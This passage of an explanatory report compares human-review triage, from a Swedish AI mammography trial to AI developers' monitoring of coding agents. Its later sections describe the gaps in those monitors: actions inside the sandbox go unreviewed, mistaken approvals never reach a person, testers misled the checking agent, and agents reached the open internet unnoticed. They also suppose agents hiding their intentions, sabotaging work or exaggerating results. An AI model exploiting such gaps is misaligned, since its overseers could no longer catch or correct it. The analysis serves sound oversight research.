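The averages don't show that the results were all-or-nothing. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29 of the 30, and that rule released 25% of the answers after a single perfect score.

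The method needs so many evaluations partly because it divides its trial questions evenly among three minimum scores, and far more answers reach the two lower ones. The published rates imply that at most about one evaluation in eight was of an answer with a perfect score. An organisation that already suspected that only the strictest minimum was safe could test that one alone and might need far fewer evaluations, but it would have to decide this before seeing the results.

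On 1,676 harder questions, the rule that required a perfect score had an observed error rate of 1.5%. Even so, the method never approved it for a 5% limit with 800 evaluations. For a 10% limit, the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. In simulations, the method needed 600 evaluations to reach 90% automation reliably when the margin was 5 percentage points, and 16,300 when it was 1 point.

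In the main experiment, Cho and Sun used the dataset's reference answers instead of expert grading, with a revised grading program and AI-assisted checks against the original reports. If experts graded the answers and disagreed with one another, the method could need more evaluations. The guarantee also assumes that the models and the mix of questions stay the same, and it treats every error as equally serious. If an organisation will tolerate a harm in only one of every 10,000 released outputs, the earlier formula, 3/n, implies about 30,000 evaluations without a failure.

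### Dividing reviews between correcting and learning

An audit takes reviews away from cases where the team expects people to correct the check. The team can limit this loss by giving up the least useful reviews on its list. Suppose it can review 1,000 of 10,000 cases a week, and the last 100 reviews in its ranking add an average of 0.03 correct verdicts each. If it uses those 100 reviews for a random audit instead, it loses about three correct verdicts a week.

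The audit gains more correct verdicts than it loses if it uncovers a group of cases that the team should have been reviewing. Suppose 300 cases a week are of a type on which the check is confident but people are 20 percentage points more accurate. A weekly audit of 100 cases would include about three of them, so after ten weeks the team would have about 30 such cases and would have lost a total of 30 correct verdicts by running the audit. If it then moved 300 reviews that each add 0.05 correct verdicts to this group, it would gain 300 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 45 correct verdicts every week.

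It wouldn't be certain of that after ten weeks. With 30 cases, the estimated lead of 20 points could typically be off by 9, and someone would have to notice that the cases were of the same type. It would be sensible to audit more cases of that type before changing the routing rule.

The best share of reviews to devote to learning changes over time. Saketos and colleagues' cautious method starts with many reviews and needs fewer as evidence builds up. This suits a model whose accuracy stays the same, but developers replace models and users find new tasks for them. A team could therefore audit heavily after each change and then audit less, while always keeping some random audits of confident verdicts. For rare and serious harms, more random audits would add little, and the time is better spent on planted cases.

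Auditors should judge cases without seeing the check's verdict, because seeing it could lead them to repeat the check's mistakes. When they disagree with the check, a more expert reviewer can decide which verdict was right. The team also has to record each case's chance of being selected for the audit, which it needs to weight the results correctly.

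## Triage in use, from breast screening to AI agents

Most of the experiments so far tested one piece of a triage policy, such as a confidence threshold or a form of assistance. A Swedish breast-screening trial tested a complete policy against standard practice and counted the cancers each missed. AI developers use triage on a far larger scale to check what their agents do, but they have published much less about how well it works.

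### One reader or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested a policy under which often only one radiologist read the mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

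An AI system, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to the trial's interim report in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023), one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, and the score only determined whether a second radiologist did too.

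ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rule accounts for a saving of about that size. If one examination in ten needs two readings and the rest need one, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

The table shows the results, with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one.

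| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided to call the new policy no worse than the old one if that upper limit stayed below 20%, which it only just did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI, although the data are also compatible with no change.

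The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening caught about 338 cancers and missed 82, while double reading caught about 262 and missed 93. AI-supported screening therefore caught 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced later. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones caught were probably growing too slowly for anyone to notice them within two years, though chance may account for some of the difference. Early treatment may save some of these women's lives, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, and both outcomes raise sensitivity.

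Triage directly explains the saving in readings, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers found, because it only removed second readers. The more likely cause is the AI output that radiologists saw. They had the risk score for every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas of the image. A high score may also have made them search harder, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The trial can't separate these effects because it had only two groups. Separating them would require a third group, in which the AI chose the number of readers but the readers saw none of its output, and ideally a fourth, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI output.

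The trial didn't test the AI system alone either, so it doesn't establish complementarity. Radiologists with this system caught more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, while doing a little over half as many readings. A hospital with a different system can't assume the same benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI predictions did not make the 227 radiologists more accurate on average.

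### Approving an agent's actions

A mammogram can wait a few days for a second reader, but a coding agent that needs permission stops work until it gets an answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles permission requests in Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. By default, the user has to approve anything beyond those limits. Many of the requests are for mundane actions, such as fetching a web page. Users who tire of them can switch to "Full Access", which removes the limits.

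Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a third option. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow the action. This agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and bases its decision on the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI uses a separate agent because one that is trying to finish a task may treat approval as just another obstacle.

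Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the checking agent | 720 |
| The checking agent approved | 713 |
| The checking agent denied | 7 |
| After a denial, Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| After a denial, Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

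Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of 3. That is 240 times as many, close to OpenAI's general estimate of 200. The ratios vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings, so they will probably differ at another company.

The first stage of this policy sends an action for review based on where it would take effect, however harmless it looks. A wrongly confident model therefore can't skip the review, as it could with a confidence threshold. But the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox get no review. OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the sandbox and its limits on files and network access stay the same, so the safety of those actions depends on the limits. Some requests still go straight to the user. For example, the user must approve access to each app that Codex operates on a computer.

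### How OpenAI tested the checking agent

Trębacz and colleagues used real requests to measure how often the checking agent interferes with ordinary work, and mostly artificial ones to measure how often it stops something dangerous.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from March 2026 that users had approved | approved 99.1% |
| Overeager actions, such as an unintended data transfer or an irreversible operation | denied 90.3% |
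| Actions prompted by malicious instructions in outside content | denied 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), a set of longer agent transcripts | denied at least one action in 96.1% |

OpenAI used artificial cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the denial rates apply to real attacks only if those resemble the artificial ones. The 99.3% figure also covers just three kinds of attack. When the researchers added others, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block and that they often agreed with the checking agent, so part of the drop may reflect how the cases were labelled. The MonitoringBench test is more lenient than the others because denying any single action in a transcript counts as a success, even if that action was harmless.

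The 99.1% is ambiguous for a different reason. It measures agreement with users' approvals, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, sometimes because of approval fatigue. So some of the 0.9% that the checking agent denied may have been dangerous actions that a user had approved. Reading a sample of those disagreements would show how many were false alarms and how many were human mistakes.

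OpenAI also didn't test users on the same artificial cases, so its results can't show whether the checking agent is more accurate than the people it replaces. The agent could miss one overeager action in ten and still be a large improvement if tired users miss half of them. In practice, the alternative may be even worse than review by tired users, since Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had written rules that let a whole class of commands run without approval.

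People review only requests that Auto-review has denied, so they can't correct its mistaken approvals. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and the checking agent denies 90 of them. If it approves 99.1% of requests overall, it denies 900, so only one denial in ten is right. Codex finds another way after some of these denials, and users decide the rest. They may release harmless actions that the checking agent blocked by mistake, or harmful ones that it blocked correctly, but they never see the 10 harmful actions it approved. Under the cost rule for flagged and passed cases, human review of flagged actions mainly saves time, while review of passed actions could prevent harm. OpenAI has kept only the review of flagged actions.

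That may still be the right choice when nearly all requests are harmless and each one would interrupt someone. Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a complete defence. In some cases, their testers could mislead the checking agent into approving a request. The researchers add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for those risks. To discourage Codex from trying again, the system ends a task after repeated denials.

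Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar "auto mode", in which software blocks actions it classes as high-risk and lets the others run without a prompt. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such software stops only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. Two companies with the same product may therefore have quite different protection.

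Anthropic has introduced a stricter procedure for its own model evaluations. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to leave a test environment. When the software detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so it is reasonable to end the task before a person reviews it. If a false alarm ended an engineer's day-long coding task, the engineer would probably look for a way to switch the software off.

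Similar concerns affect how developers set the sensitivity of their checks. OpenAI automatically reviews every proposed change to its code. Its researchers trained the reviewing software to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would also find slightly fewer bugs. They argued that people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms, so it ends up catching no bugs.

### Which agent transcripts people read

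Approval systems check an action before it happens. AI developers also use software to scan transcripts of their agents' work afterwards, and a few of those transcripts are passed to a person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two separately, as "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring".

Pistillo and colleagues pieced together the volumes at Anthropic from two company documents. They took the rate of flags from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the number of human reviews from the *Risk Report*. The cases pass through these stages:

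1. Software reads transcripts from the company's most-used internal platform, and flags one or two in every thousand. This produces about 100,000 flags a week, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts.
2. More software filters out likely false positives.
3. Software summarises what remains.
4. People review about 50 cases a week.

Only about one flag in 2,000, and less than one transcript in a million, reaches a person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's document, adds that the people who review these are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be trying to cause it. It also notes that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents.

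When people can review so few flags, the number of real problems they find depends mostly on the filter. Suppose 100 of the week's 100,000 flags point to real problems. Reviewers who picked 50 flags a week at random would find a real problem about once every 20 weeks. If the filter chose the 50 and half of them were real, reviewers would find 25 real problems a week, but the other 75 would never reach them. Reviewers would also learn little about the flags as a whole from a random sample of this size. If they read 50 random flags and found no real problems, up to 6% of all flags, or 6,000 a week, could still point to real problems.

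The summaries also shape what reviewers know about a case. Anthropic calls the method "recursive summarization", presumably because software summarises parts of a long transcript and then summarises the summaries. Summaries are a form of assistance, so they carry the risks that Jain and colleagues found when reviewers saw an AI's reasoning and verdict. If a summary omits the one suspicious step in a thousand, a reviewer who relies on it will miss that step. Anthropic reported that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", so it can't say with much confidence how often those two stages miss a real problem that the filter passed on to them.

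At OpenAI, too, very few transcripts reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from a March 2026 company document, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, that OpenAI's monitoring escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts for review, or 10 to 100 in every million. This doesn't show that OpenAI reviews its agents more thoroughly than Anthropic, because the two companies count different things on different systems, and an escalation rate doesn't measure how many problems there were to find.

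Anthropic also uses triage to find misuse by customers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. Claude names the kind of harm, if any, and scores the conversation's priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

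The priority score is useful because even a low rate of false alarms produces a long queue. At the 1% rate in the study, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags. Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. The misses were therefore concentrated among the less urgent cases, as they should be in triage. However, these percentages leave out harmful conversations that both automated checks missed, and models tend to share errors. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so it does not share all of their errors.

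Flags are also useless if they don't reach a review queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking harmful biological content in contractors' chats. The same setting turned off logging, so flagged chats were never reviewed. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written during that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. A planted test case that had to reach a reviewer could have revealed the problem, which a test of the filter's accuracy would have missed.

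### The time between an action and a response

Monitoring after the fact can limit harm only if someone acts on it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the human review, and from the review to the remedy. They illustrate this with an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that.

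The total delay was at most 2 hours and 48 minutes, and nearly 90% of it came after a person had started looking. Faster software could have saved 15 minutes at most, and more reviewers could have saved three. The published times don't show whether the person needed the 2.5 hours to understand the transcript, get permission or carry out the shutdown, and each would call for a different remedy. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in 2.5 hours. One option is to let reviewers pause an agent on suspicion and investigate afterwards. OpenAI seems to expect something like this, since Pistillo and colleagues infer from its documents that reviewers should either dismiss an alert quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

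At Anthropic, reviews of internal transcripts almost always take place within a week, and within a few days when a model is new. That is fast enough to notice and correct a pattern of bad behavior in a model, but too slow to stop most individual actions. A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. They acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, but say it is unclear whether that would be enough in a severe incident.

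Problems go undetected longest when no check is designed to find them. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search shows that software can go through an enormous archive once someone knows what to look for. Until then, the transcripts went unread, and adding reviewers to work through the usual flags would not have guaranteed finding them.

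### Comparing the policies

The table compares what a person does under four of these policies.

| Policy | What brings a case to a person | What the person sees | Can the review stop the action? | Has anyone measured human accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | one reader for every case; a high AI score adds a second | the images, the AI's score and sometimes its marks | not applicable; it can lead to earlier treatment | yes, for readers with AI, using two years of follow-up |
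| OpenAI's Auto-review | a denial after which Codex can't continue | the request that Codex could not carry out | yes, but only for actions the software has already denied | no |
| OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents | an alert from software | an alert about the agent's activity | it can end a run, but not undo earlier actions | no published test |
| Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents | a flag that survives automated filtering | a case that software has selected and summarised | rarely, since it may come days later | not extensively |

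In breast screening, a radiologist reads even the cases that the AI considers safe, and so has a chance to correct its confident mistakes. Under the other three policies, a person sees a case only after software has found something wrong with it, so nobody reviews a harmful action that the software confidently passes. AI developers could hardly have people read all 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, but they could send reviewers a small random sample of those that no software has flagged.

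The right moment for a review depends on whether someone can reverse the harm. An action that could delete a database or leak a password needs a check beforehand, even if the check causes delays. If an agent writes poor code or exaggerates its results, a review days later may be enough, because an engineer can still fix the work. Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews are therefore probably more useful for learning about its models than for stopping them from doing harm.

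The largest difference is in the evidence. The Swedish researchers could compare two policies fairly because they assigned women to them at random, and because most cancers that screening misses are eventually discovered. An agent's sabotage may never come to light, so AI developers can't simply wait and count their misses. In other respects, they are better placed than a hospital to run such a trial, because they have far more cases and can assign transcripts to different kinds of review without asking patients to accept a risk.

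For example, Anthropic could plant flaws in copies of old transcripts, give half of its reviewers the usual summaries and the other half the full text, and compare how many flaws each group catches. It would need about 120 planted cases in each group to distinguish a 70% catch rate from an 85% one. That would take about five weeks at the current pace of 50 human reviews a week, or somewhat longer if full transcripts take more time to read.
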